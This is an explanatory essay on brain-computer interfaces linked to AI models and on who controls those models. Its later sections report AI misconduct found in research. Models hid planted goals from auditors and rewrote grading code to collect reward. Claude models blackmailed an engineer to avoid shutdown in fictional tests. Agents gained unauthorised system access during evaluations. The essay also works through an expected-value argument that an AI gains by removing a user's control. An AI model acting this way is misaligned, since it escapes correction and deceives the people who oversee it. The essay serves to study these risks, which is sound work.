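Software can also produce fluent sentences with no contribution from the brain. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found this when they re-examined attempts to turn EEG into text in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* EEG (electroencephalography) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but its signal is far more blurred than an implant's.

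The EEG recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and the models had to reproduce the text each person had read. Jo and colleagues trained one version of each model on the recordings and another on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. The results were almost the same. On a standard measure of how many words match the original, a model built on the language model BART scored 13.7 when trained and tested on EEG, and 14.2 when trained and tested on random numbers. One of the three language models scored up to one point higher with EEG, which is too small a gain to be useful.

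Earlier studies had reported much higher scores because they used teacher forcing, a testing method in which researchers give the model the correct previous word before it predicts each new one. A model given the correct text so far can predict many words from the patterns of English alone. With teacher forcing, BART scored about 39 on both EEG and noise.

Without that help, the models produced stock sentences. When a person had read a lukewarm film review, a model trained on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The version trained on noise produced a sentence about someone's education at the University of Virginia. In terms of Bayes' rule, the signal carried almost no information about which words the person had read, so P(signal | word) was about the same for every word and only the prior was left to determine the output.

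The problem persisted after the paper was published. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several leading systems have had to rely on teacher forcing in their tests because they can't generate useful text without it.

With implants, a decoder that gets 99 per cent of the words right in sentences researchers put on a screen must be getting most of its information from the brain. A prior alone couldn't predict those sentences. But a buyer can't tell from the output whether a system relies mostly on the brain or on its prior, since both kinds produce good English. Feeding the software noise instead of brain signals is an easy way to find out, and anyone selling a device that reads intentions should be willing to publish the result.

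### Suggested replies and imagined commands

A decoder guesses which words someone is trying to say, while a chatbot can propose words the person has not yet thought of. Bradford Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, had a chatbot suggest replies so he could pick one instead of composing his own.

At Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per character, a 20-word reply carries about 100 bits. If a chatbot offers four drafts, the user provides only two bits by picking one, and the chatbot supplies the rest.

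Picking a draft is still a real choice, because the user reads the drafts before one is sent and can reject all four. For someone who types slowly, it may also be the only way to answer before the conversation moves on. But approving a sentence is weaker evidence of what a person thinks than writing it. If composing a reply takes two minutes and choosing one takes two seconds, a user will often accept something that is merely close. Suppose a friend asks a man whether he enjoyed her visit, and all four drafts are enthusiastic. If he found the visit tiring, he may pick the mildest draft, and she will get the chatbot's guess at what people usually say after visits instead of his opinion.

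In late October 2026, Neuralink demonstrated a system that can carry out actions as well as write. Its user was Kenneth Shock, who has had ALS for seven years and takes part in the company's speech trial. According to ForkLog's *neuralink patient plays world of warcraft using mind control*, his implant works much like the one from Davis. The software decodes phonemes, combines them into words and reads them out in his original voice.

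新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes how Shock can now start an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then names a task. The agent runs on Grok, the AI model from another of Musk's companies. In the demonstration, it took over the screen and opened YouTube without further instructions. Neuralink's engineers had stayed in Shock's home for 72 hours and built eight new features. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports that Shock also typed into apps without a keyboard and called his wife using his synthetic voice.

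新智元 contrasts this with moving a cursor by thought. A cursor user may need dozens or hundreds of small movements and clicks for one task, and has to watch throughout. With an agent, the user sends one sentence and the software works out the steps. The article presents this as a way around the bandwidth limit, because one sentence produces a long series of operations without extra electrodes.

Grok supplies the extra operations, so the decoder first guesses the sentence and the agent then guesses what the sentence calls for. If one word in 17 is wrong and errors occur at random, an eight-word command is decoded correctly about 62 per cent of the time. At the Davis system's best accuracy, the figure is 94 per cent. The agent may be able to repair a garbled command by inferring what the user probably meant, but this again relies on its prior.

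The user also has fewer chances to step in. Someone moving a cursor towards the wrong button can stop before clicking, but someone who has handed over a whole task sees mistakes only as they happen or afterwards. This hardly matters with YouTube, where the user can easily close the wrong video. An agent that sends emails or pays bills should show the user what it is about to do and wait for approval. Approving takes one bit of input, but the user has to read the plan first, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

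### Sharing control of a movement

The Davis system lets its user select buttons by looking at them, and the software gently pulls his gaze pointer towards the centre of the nearest button. This is a mild form of shared control, which combines the user's command with the software's into one action. Stronger forms help people steer wheelchairs and robot arms, and they depend on the software correctly inferring where the user wants to go.

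Often the software has a list of candidate goals and applies Bayes' rule to them as it would to words. For example, a robot arm is above a table, and the camera software recognises a cup and a plate, both to the left of the robot's hand. The user wants the telephone on the right, which the software doesn't recognise, and so sends five commands to go right.

Neither listed goal explains these commands well, but brain signals are noisy, so the software allows for some commands in the wrong direction. Suppose it puts the chance of a "right" command at 0.2 if the user wants the nearby plate and at 0.1 if the user wants the more distant cup. Each "right" command then doubles the odds in favour of the plate. If the two goals start out equally likely, the odds after five commands are 32 to one, and the software calculates a 97 per cent chance that the user wants the plate, even though the user has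 only been trying to move away from it.

This happens because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one. Someone who wanted the plate would give five "right" commands in a row only about 1 time in 3,000. Someone who wanted the cup would do so even less often, and the software compares only these two goals.

Having settled on a goal, the software blends its own command with the user's. A simple formula for this is

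action = (1 − α) × user command + α × assistant command

where α is the assistant's share of the control, between 0 and 1. Let +1 mean full speed to the right and −1 full speed to the left. The user sends +1, the assistant sends −1 because it is heading for the plate, and α is 0.7. The result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. The hand moves left, away from the telephone, while the user is commanding it to go right as hard as possible. This happens whenever α is above 0.5. At 0.4 the hand would move the right way, but at only a fifth of full speed.

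An engineer might still choose 0.7 because it works very well when the goal is on the list. Suppose the decoder gets the direction wrong three times in ten. In ten commands, a user working alone takes seven steps forward and three back, a net gain of four. If the assistant has the right goal, the seven correct commands give full steps and the three wrong ones still give 0.4 of a step each in the right direction, for a total of 8.2, about twice as far. But if the user wants something the designers didn't list and the assistant has the wrong goal, the setting that protects against noise also overrules the user, and the same ten commands leave the hand 5.8 steps further from where the user wants it.

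Designers can reduce this problem by adding "none of these" to the list. This option could start with a probability of only 5 per cent, with the rest split equally between the cup and the plate. If the software assumes that a user with some other goal is as likely to go right as left, the same five commands raise the probability of "none of these" to about 91 per cent, and the software can hand control back. Designers can also reduce the help as the user improves. The Davis team does this when its user calibrates his cursor each day, starting with assistance and phasing it out.

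Lee and colleagues (2025) tested shared control at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Participants wore EEG electrodes, and an AI "copilot" helped them move a cursor or a robot arm. The copilot helped both to infer what the user intended and to complete the task, according to the engineering school's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025).

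Particle.news' *UCLA Study Shows AI 'Co‑Pilot' Makes Wearable BCI Faster* reports that four participants moved the cursor to eight targets and used the arm to relocate four blocks. All four finished faster with the copilot, and a participant with paralysis gained the most. According to the study's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, the cursor copilot raised this participant's rate of hitting targets 3.9-fold. The participant also used the arm to move random blocks to random places, which they could not do without a copilot.

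For that participant, losing some control over the details was plainly worth it. The result is harder to extend to daily life because it comes from one paralysed person and because the tasks limited what the user could want. The copilot could safely assume that the user wanted one of the eight targets, but a kitchen holds hundreds of things, and people sometimes want to push one aside or just point at it.

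A version of the noise test would also show how much of the choosing the user still does. With eight equally likely targets, a copilot that received no brain signal would pick the right one an eighth of the time, so any success beyond that has to come from the user.

### Wrong guesses and conflicting goals

The examples of the man who said "now", the model that wrote about a congressman and the arm that went for the plate all involve errors of inference. In each case the software would have done what the user wanted if it had guessed correctly. Software whose goal conflicts with the user's has a different fault, because it tends towards an outcome the user would reject even when it has correctly inferred what the user means.

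The two faults sit in different parts of the calculation. An assistant that chooses between possible actions can score each action a by

Σ P(g | signal) × V(a, g)

and take the action with the highest score. The sum runs over the goals g that the user might have. P(g | signal) is how probable each goal is given the signal, and V(a, g) is how much the assistant's scoring rule values the action if that is the user's goal. Errors of inference are errors in P, while a conflicting goal is in V.

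Suppose an assistant that drafts replies is 90 per cent sure its user wants to end a conversation. It has two drafts, "good night" and a question that will keep the user talking. If V is 1 for a draft that does what the user wants and 0 for one that doesn't, "good night" scores 0.9 and the question scores 0.1. If the developers instead trained the assistant to lengthen conversations, V is the number of extra minutes a draft is likely to produce. "Good night" then scores zero and the question might score five, so the assistant would choose the question even if it were certain that the user wanted to stop.

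In the second case, a better brain link would not help and could do harm, because its signals might reveal which questions the user finds hardest to leave unanswered.

A single unwanted reply doesn't show whether the software misread the user or has a conflicting goal, but a long record of replies can. Misreadings become rarer as the signal of the user's intent gets clearer, while a conflicting goal keeps biasing replies in the same direction. The test is imperfect because a prior can also bias replies in one direction. A language model that learned from other people's writing will tend to turn an unusual remark into a common one, and a user with unusual opinions might notice this every day. A sufficiently clear signal would overcome that bias, but it would not change what an assistant gets rewarded for.

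Some departures from the user's words are deliberate and harmless. The Davis system has a profanity filter, which keeps certain words off the screen even when the decoder correctly identifies what the man is trying to say. The filter is harmless because he knows it is there and can turn it off himself.

None of the speech implants or copilots described here has shown signs of a conflicting goal. They do narrow jobs, and their makers score them on whether they got the user's word or target right. The concern is greater with chatbots and agents, which supply far more of the result and whose scoring rules were not written for the individual user alone.

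Correction also works better against wrong guesses than against a wrong goal. When the Davis user confirms that a sentence is right, the system adds it to the decoder's training data, and later guesses improve. A user of the assistant that prolongs conversations can also delete an unwanted question, but if the assistant learns from the deletion while its scoring rule stays the same, it will learn to write questions he is less likely to delete.

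## Where the AI component's goals come from

The assistant that prolonged conversations had a scoring rule simple enough to write on one line, but a general-purpose model goes through several kinds of training, each with its own measure of success. Its dispositions are the combined effect of all that training on its weights.

### How training shapes a general-purpose model

Training begins with prediction. In pretraining, the model receives passages from a huge collection of documents and predicts each next token, a word or part of a word. The process adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for one prediction is

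loss = −log₂ P(token | text so far)

The training loss is Shannon's measure of information applied to the model's predictions. The lower the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the higher the loss. The formula has no term for truth or kindness. Predicting a villain's lines correctly lowers the loss just as predicting a nurse's does, so a pretrained model can continue a text as many different characters.

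Developers then train the model on judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights so that the reward model scores its answers more highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reported in January 2022 that models trained with human feedback followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 did. A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) described updating both models weekly with new human judgements.

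The reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want, and it can be wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the reward model Anthropic used for its Claude models at the time was poor at assessing how an AI should behave when the AI itself faces an ethical dilemma.

Reinforcement learning on tasks uses a more mechanical score, such as whether a program passes its tests. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新论文* (2026) gives the example of a model that collects the reward by changing the grading code instead of fixing the program. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described the same problem in December 2016, in an agent that put collecting reward signals ahead of other measures of success.

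Some developers also write down how the model should behave and train it on the text. Anthropic, for example, calls its document a constitution and generates other documents and stories that illustrate it.

Finally, the model receives instructions when someone uses it. These are part of the input and can change its behaviour a great deal, but they do not change its weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how much the effect of the same instruction can depend on earlier training. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. In testing, they told every model only that it was "PRISM-4", the product of a fictitious company. Each showed its own planted behaviour more than the original model did.

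### Goals that the developers did not intend

A model can also learn to hide a goal. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever a reward model scored highly, including answers the reward model was known to overrate, and not to reveal this goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that they then asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it, using conversations, tools for inspecting the model's internals, and its training data. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Most people who use an AI model, with or without an implant, also lack access to its training data.

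Sheshadri and colleagues measured this difficulty. They trained their 56 models not to confess, then had an AI investigator question each one repeatedly and make ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. These results are discouraging for the hope that a brain link would let people see an AI's goals directly, though the investigator was a fairly small model and better tools may come.

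In both studies, researchers planted the goals deliberately. The studies show that a goal can survive questioning, but not that ordinary training produces such goals.

Betley and colleagues' result was closer to an accident. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the effect disappeared in a control experiment that presented the same code as material for a security course. In the first experiment, the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would hand over bad code without a warning.

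Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though it gave the model only a score for each answer and no bad examples to copy. In a more realistic test, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

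Pretraining seems to be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a nasty character, and it was active in every model that had become misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four other models to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Narrow training appears to bring out a character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the relevant directions throughout training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero.

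The damage is also easy to repair once someone notices it. Wang's team restored a model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 200 harmless examples. Noticing the damage is harder, because asking the model may not reveal it. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as harmful and others identified as aligned AI systems.

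### When alignment training carries over

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. Kutasov and colleagues studied a failure that Anthropic had not intended. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime. The team considered whether later training had rewarded this by mistake, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Anthropic's safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model was using tools on its own, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories.

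Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on answers in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of such data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate stayed at 19 per cent.

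Training on the advice data also improved the model's results on a broader audit, unlike training on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on such near-copies. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have missed.

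In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The team does not expect its methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage cheating.

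Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's summary rather than a measured failure rate. It is less encouraging than Kutasov's results but compatible with them, since Kutasov's team also found that most of the obvious methods worked badly.

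In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from a memo for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If current models are that well aligned, a person who connected their brain to a leading chatbot today would probably get an AI component with decent goals.

### Why a brain link leaves the model unchanged

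None of these experiments tested a model connected to a brain. Their results should still apply to a model that receives text decoded from brain activity, because if the model's weights are fixed, the source of the text can affect its output only through the text itself.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but the model's weights and settings fix P(y | x), the probability that it produces output y given input x. If Kenneth Shock's implant produces the sentence "book me a taxi" and a stranger types the same sentence after the same earlier text, each possible reply has the same probability in both cases.

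With a decoder in front of the model, the probability of an output given some brain activity b is

P(y | b) = Σ P(x | b) × P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the texts x that the decoder might produce. Better electrodes and decoders improve P(x | b), the chance that the right text reaches the model. They don't affect P(y | x), which training has already set. With a perfect decoder, the user gets exactly what they would have got by typing.

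Suppose a shopping assistant recommends its maker's products in 30 per cent of its answers, whether or not they are the best choice. Even with a perfect link between the user and the assistant, it would still recommend those products in 30 per cent of its answers.

A brain implant can change a model's behaviour by changing what the user sends it. People with implants might ask more questions or share more private thoughts, and the software might add a note about their mood. Models can be very sensitive to context. In one of Anthropic's fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But a model's responses to context also come from its training, and a new context can bring out bad behaviour as well as good. Anthropic's training on conversations did not prepare Claude for using tools on its own, and such training might not prepare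 a model for a constant stream of half-formed thoughts either.

### Feeding brain signals directly into the model

An advocate of merging might have in mind a closer connection than sending text to a chatbot. Developers could instead train an adapter, a small network that converts recordings of brain activity into the lists of numbers the language model uses internally to represent words. They would leave the model's own weights unchanged.

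The adapter then differs from a keyboard, because it can give the model inputs that no keyboard can produce. The frozen weights still determine how the model responds to each input, but the adapter can trigger responses that ordinary text might never bring out. Experiments with personas suggest how large the effect could be. Vetter and colleagues amplified single features inside well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, without changing any weights. Adjusting features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour.

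An adapter might therefore change a model's character, for better or worse, without anyone planning it. This is only a possibility, because the researchers chose the features that had the most effect, while an adapter's developers would have a different aim.

What the adapter learns depends on the training loss its developers choose. If they train it to reproduce the words the user was trying to say, it will work much like an ordinary decoder. But if they train it to increase how often the user accepts the model's answers, it may learn to present the user's thoughts in whatever form leads the model to give answers the user accepts.

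Developers could go further and retrain the whole model on one user. A common form of reinforcement learning aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

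where r(x, y) is the reward for giving the answer y to the input x. The new model's behaviour is thus the old model's behaviour, reweighted by the reward.

Suppose a user asks about a risky investment. The old model warns against it 90 per cent of the time and encourages it 10 per cent of the time. This user has tended to rate encouragement one point higher than caution, and β is 0.5. Retraining multiplies the odds of encouragement by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10 to 45 per cent. The model now fits the user's ratings better, though its advice may be worse for the user.

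When two answers earn the same reward, retraining leaves their relative odds as the earlier training set them. If a user's ratings depend only on how pleasant a reply is, retraining won't change how the model chooses between an honest reply and an equally pleasant evasive one. Real training only approximates the ideal solution and can have side effects, as it did in the models trained on insecure code. Even in the ideal case, personal retraining adds a new source of goals but keeps much of the old one.

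A stronger reward or a smaller penalty would make the model fit the user more closely but also move it further from the model its developers tested. Kaplan found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times as much divergence.

One person could supply enough training data to affect a model's behaviour. The user of the Davis speech implant produced about two million words with it at home, not much less text than the three million tokens in Kutasov's advice dataset. His ordinary speech would probably be safer training material than the artificial examples that made models malicious. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misbehaviour only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent, and Vetter's team could not reliably cause it with human-written web documents.

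### Whether an AI would try to remove the human's influence

A model with the wrong goals might also act against the link. niplav argues that if a person can interfere with the actions of an unaligned AI system, the system has a reason to remove the person. Alignment researchers call this a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that would help with almost any goal.

For example, suppose the AI component scores its own plan at 100 and the plan its user would prefer at 60, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the user will step in and impose the second plan. Leaving the user in control has an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Removing that control has an expected score of 100 minus the expected loss from the attempt. A system that always picks the option with the highest expected score will therefore try to remove the user's control whenever that loss is below 12.

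If the plans with and without the user score the same, the AI gains nothing by removing the user. The incentive is also weaker if the user is unlikely to interfere or the AI is likely to get caught. But a strict maximiser would act on any gain that outweighed the downsides, however small, and would keep looking for ways to reduce those downsides. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is "already aligned, or not a maximizer".

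niplav assumes that AI systems are maximisers because the mathematical alternatives seemed unsatisfactory, which is a reason of convenience. Reinforcement learning does push the weights towards higher reward, but the resulting model need not calculate or pursue reward when someone uses it. It may simply have habits that earned reward in the past.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far models' failures look like the pursuit of a goal. They gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the errors into bias, which pushes the results the same way each time, and variance, which scatters them. In the simplest version of this calculation,

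incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model's incoherence is the share of its mean squared error that comes from variance. If its average result is off by 3 units and the variance is 1, its incoherence is 1/10, and its failures look systematic. If the average is off by 1 and the variance is 9, its incoherence is 9/10, and its failures look more erratic. In the experiments, larger models were not consistently more coherent. The team expects AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal.

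That counts against treating today's models as strict maximisers, but a coupled system can go wrong with much less than strict maximisation. In its blackmail test, Anthropic gave models the goal of serving American interests and told them that an engineer was about to shut them down. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they could not serve the goal after a shutdown. This is the step niplav describes, and nobody had shown that these models were maximisers. The blackmail required only a goal, a person in the way and the lack of a strong enough disposition against it.

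The same test shows that this step isn't inevitable. After training on the advice data, the model considered blackmail, rejected it as a violation of its values and accepted the shutdown. It still recognized that blackmail would serve its goal, but other dispositions now outweighed that reason. niplav's argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a capable model with a conflicting goal may try to reduce the user's influence unless training has given it strong enough dispositions against it.

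In a coupled system, such an attempt could be undramatic. An agent might describe its plans in whatever way gets them approved fastest, or recommend a setting that skips the approval step. The user would still feel in charge but would make fewer of the decisions.

### Narrow decoders and general agents

People who make or use implants may reply that this has little to do with the devices people have now. The network in the Davis implant only estimates which sound its user is trying to make. It doesn't plan, and it receives no information about what the listener does next. One could say its goal is to produce likely English, but that would only be another way of saying that it makes certain kinds of mistakes.

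This reply is correct about narrow decoders. A cursor or speech implant can be inaccurate, insecure or badly maintained, which are good reasons to test it carefully, but the user has no reason to fear that the decoder is pursuing a goal other than the user's.

The objection begins to matter when the AI component chooses between actions with different consequences and the user doesn't check each choice. A chatbot that drafts replies is a mild case because the user reads each draft before sending it, though the chatbot can still favour certain opinions or keep conversations going. The objection becomes serious with a general agent, which takes many steps in situations its training may not have covered and shows the user mainly the result.

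Today's agents have reached that level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, in a misconfigured test environment that had left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

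The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so an ordinary user would be less likely to see such behaviour. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models didn't need a secret ambition to behave this way. An agent given the same assignment through an implant would have had the same dispositions.

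The more extreme danger is that the AI component works to reduce the user's control. To do this, a model would have to anticipate the user's corrections and plan around them over a long task. Some models have resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, which suggests that they already have part of this ability. Such planning may also get harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a user or a monitor to read.

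Neuralink's demonstration with Kenneth Shock combined a decoder, which turned his attempted speech into text, with Grok, which acted on the text. The decoder needed only to be accurate, but Grok also needed suitable goals.

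## Who trains, updates and controls the AI component

Neuralink makes the implant and the decoder, but another company trains Grok, runs it and decides when to change it, so Neuralink did not choose Grok's goals. A person who uses the two together depends on both companies for as long as they use the system.

### From the electrodes to the model

Someone has to make the implant, train the decoder and the general model, run the model's servers and issue updates. Someone also has the power to switch each part off. For a simple cursor implant, one company can do all of this. When the system includes a general model, several companies usually share the work.

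Musk founded Grok's maker, xAI, in 2023. SpaceX, the spaceflight company he controls, bought it on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Quartz. It is now SpaceX's AI division, called SpaceXAI. Neuralink remains outside SpaceX. *Inside Elon Musk's AI Ecosystem* (Gonzales, 2026) describes Musk's companies as separate businesses with increasingly overlapping needs for data and computing power.

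Neuralink can retrain its decoder if it decodes "no" as "now", but only SpaceXAI can change Grok if it interprets a request correctly and carries it out badly. Musk's influence over both companies might get such a problem fixed quickly, but it might also make Neuralink slower than an unrelated customer to drop Grok after a bad update.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has no product yet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised about $250 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, and plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (15 January 2026), OpenAI called for AI operating systems that can "interpret intent", adjust to each user and cope with weak or unclear brain signals. It also promised to work with Merge Labs on foundation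 models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

Because such software must rely heavily on its prior, whoever trains it will strongly influence what it treats as the user's intent. OpenAI's statement does not specify who will train it or who will approve later changes. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", so he has a stake in how both companies answer these questions.

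Synchron, which began at the University of Melbourne, has the longest list of partners. Its implant, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube carrying electrodes. Doctors pass it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. According to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), ten people had received the first version by 2025, and one had used it for more than five years. The vessel wall limits how much the electrodes pick up, and Synchron tries to compensate with software. Synchron processes signals on an NVIDIA platform, connects to iPhones and iPads through a standard that Apple published, and uses an OpenAI model to suggest replies. It also announced a connection to Amazon's Alexa in September 2024.

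BiopharmaTrend reports that Synchron says it does not share users' inputs with OpenAI or store them there. This protects users' privacy but does not affect which replies the model tends to suggest.

Synchron also wants its own model. In March 2025 it announced Chiral, which it described as AI "trained directly on human neural activity" (Synchron, 2025). eWeek describes the last stage of the plan as a "self-improving, general-purpose" model built from users' anonymised data. Chiral would bring the decoder and the general model under one company. Huxiu notes that it was still only a plan in December 2026.

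| Job | Neuralink with Grok | Merge Labs with OpenAI | Synchron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the device | Neuralink | Merge Labs (in development) | Synchron |
| Trains the decoder | Neuralink | Merge Labs, with help from OpenAI | Synchron, on NVIDIA's platform |
| Trains and updates the general model | SpaceXAI | Not announced | OpenAI, for suggested replies |
| Runs the general model's servers | SpaceXAI | Not announced | OpenAI or a cloud company working for it |
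| Can switch something off | Neuralink (decoder), SpaceXAI (Grok) | Merge Labs and its model supplier | Synchron (decoder), OpenAI (model) |

When several companies are involved, it can be hard to tell whose software caused a mistake. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning in 2027 at Conduit, a start-up that decodes thoughts with a headband. Conduit's model guesses what she would say about the work on her screen and sends each guess to an OpenAI agent, which acts on it immediately. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch sets the agent to work on a chart. The guesses still exist as text, so she could check whether Conduit misread her or the agent misused a correct reading. In her version of 2030, AI companies train their models to take Conduit's internal codes directly, so there might no longer be a record showing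 which of the two mistakes occurred.

### What an update can change

The previous section treated a model's weights and settings as fixed. In practice, the company that runs a commercial model can change both. Its behaviour can be written as

P(y | x, s, w)

An AI component's output depends on the user's input, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of that input, and the model's weights. Some products let users add their own instructions, but the company's come first. A brain implant gives the user a new way to supply input, but the company still controls its standing instructions and the weights, and it can change either overnight for every user.

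Two incidents with Grok in 2025 show how much an AI's instructions can affect its answers. In February, users discovered that Grok's instructions included an order to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had altered the bot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. The company promised to publish the instructions from then on and to stop employees from changing them without review.

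An update in July did more damage. For about 16 hours, xAI's instructions encouraged its Grok bot to offend people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instructions and apologised. It blamed code around the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. If so, people using Grok elsewhere may not have been affected, but a few sentences of instruction were enough to make an unchanged model behave this way.

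The same month, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. The programmer Simon Willison looked through its instructions and found nothing that told it to do this. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company corrected this with new instructions, but the tendency apparently came from training, and the instructions only covered it up.

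Users could not refuse the change or go back to the earlier version in any of these episodes. They could stop using Grok or complain, and complaints helped get each change reversed. After May they could also read the published instructions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o's weights that made the model in ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

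OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some could switch to a different model in a menu, and anyone could ask for blunter answers, but only OpenAI could restore the old weights. Someone who relied on suggested replies to keep up a conversation would have spent several days choosing among suggestions from the flattering model.

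Central control also let OpenAI fix the model for everyone within days, including people who had noticed nothing wrong. A user may therefore reasonably prefer a supplier that issues updates to one that never does, but must then rely on the people who released a bad update to decide to fix it.

### When the company stops

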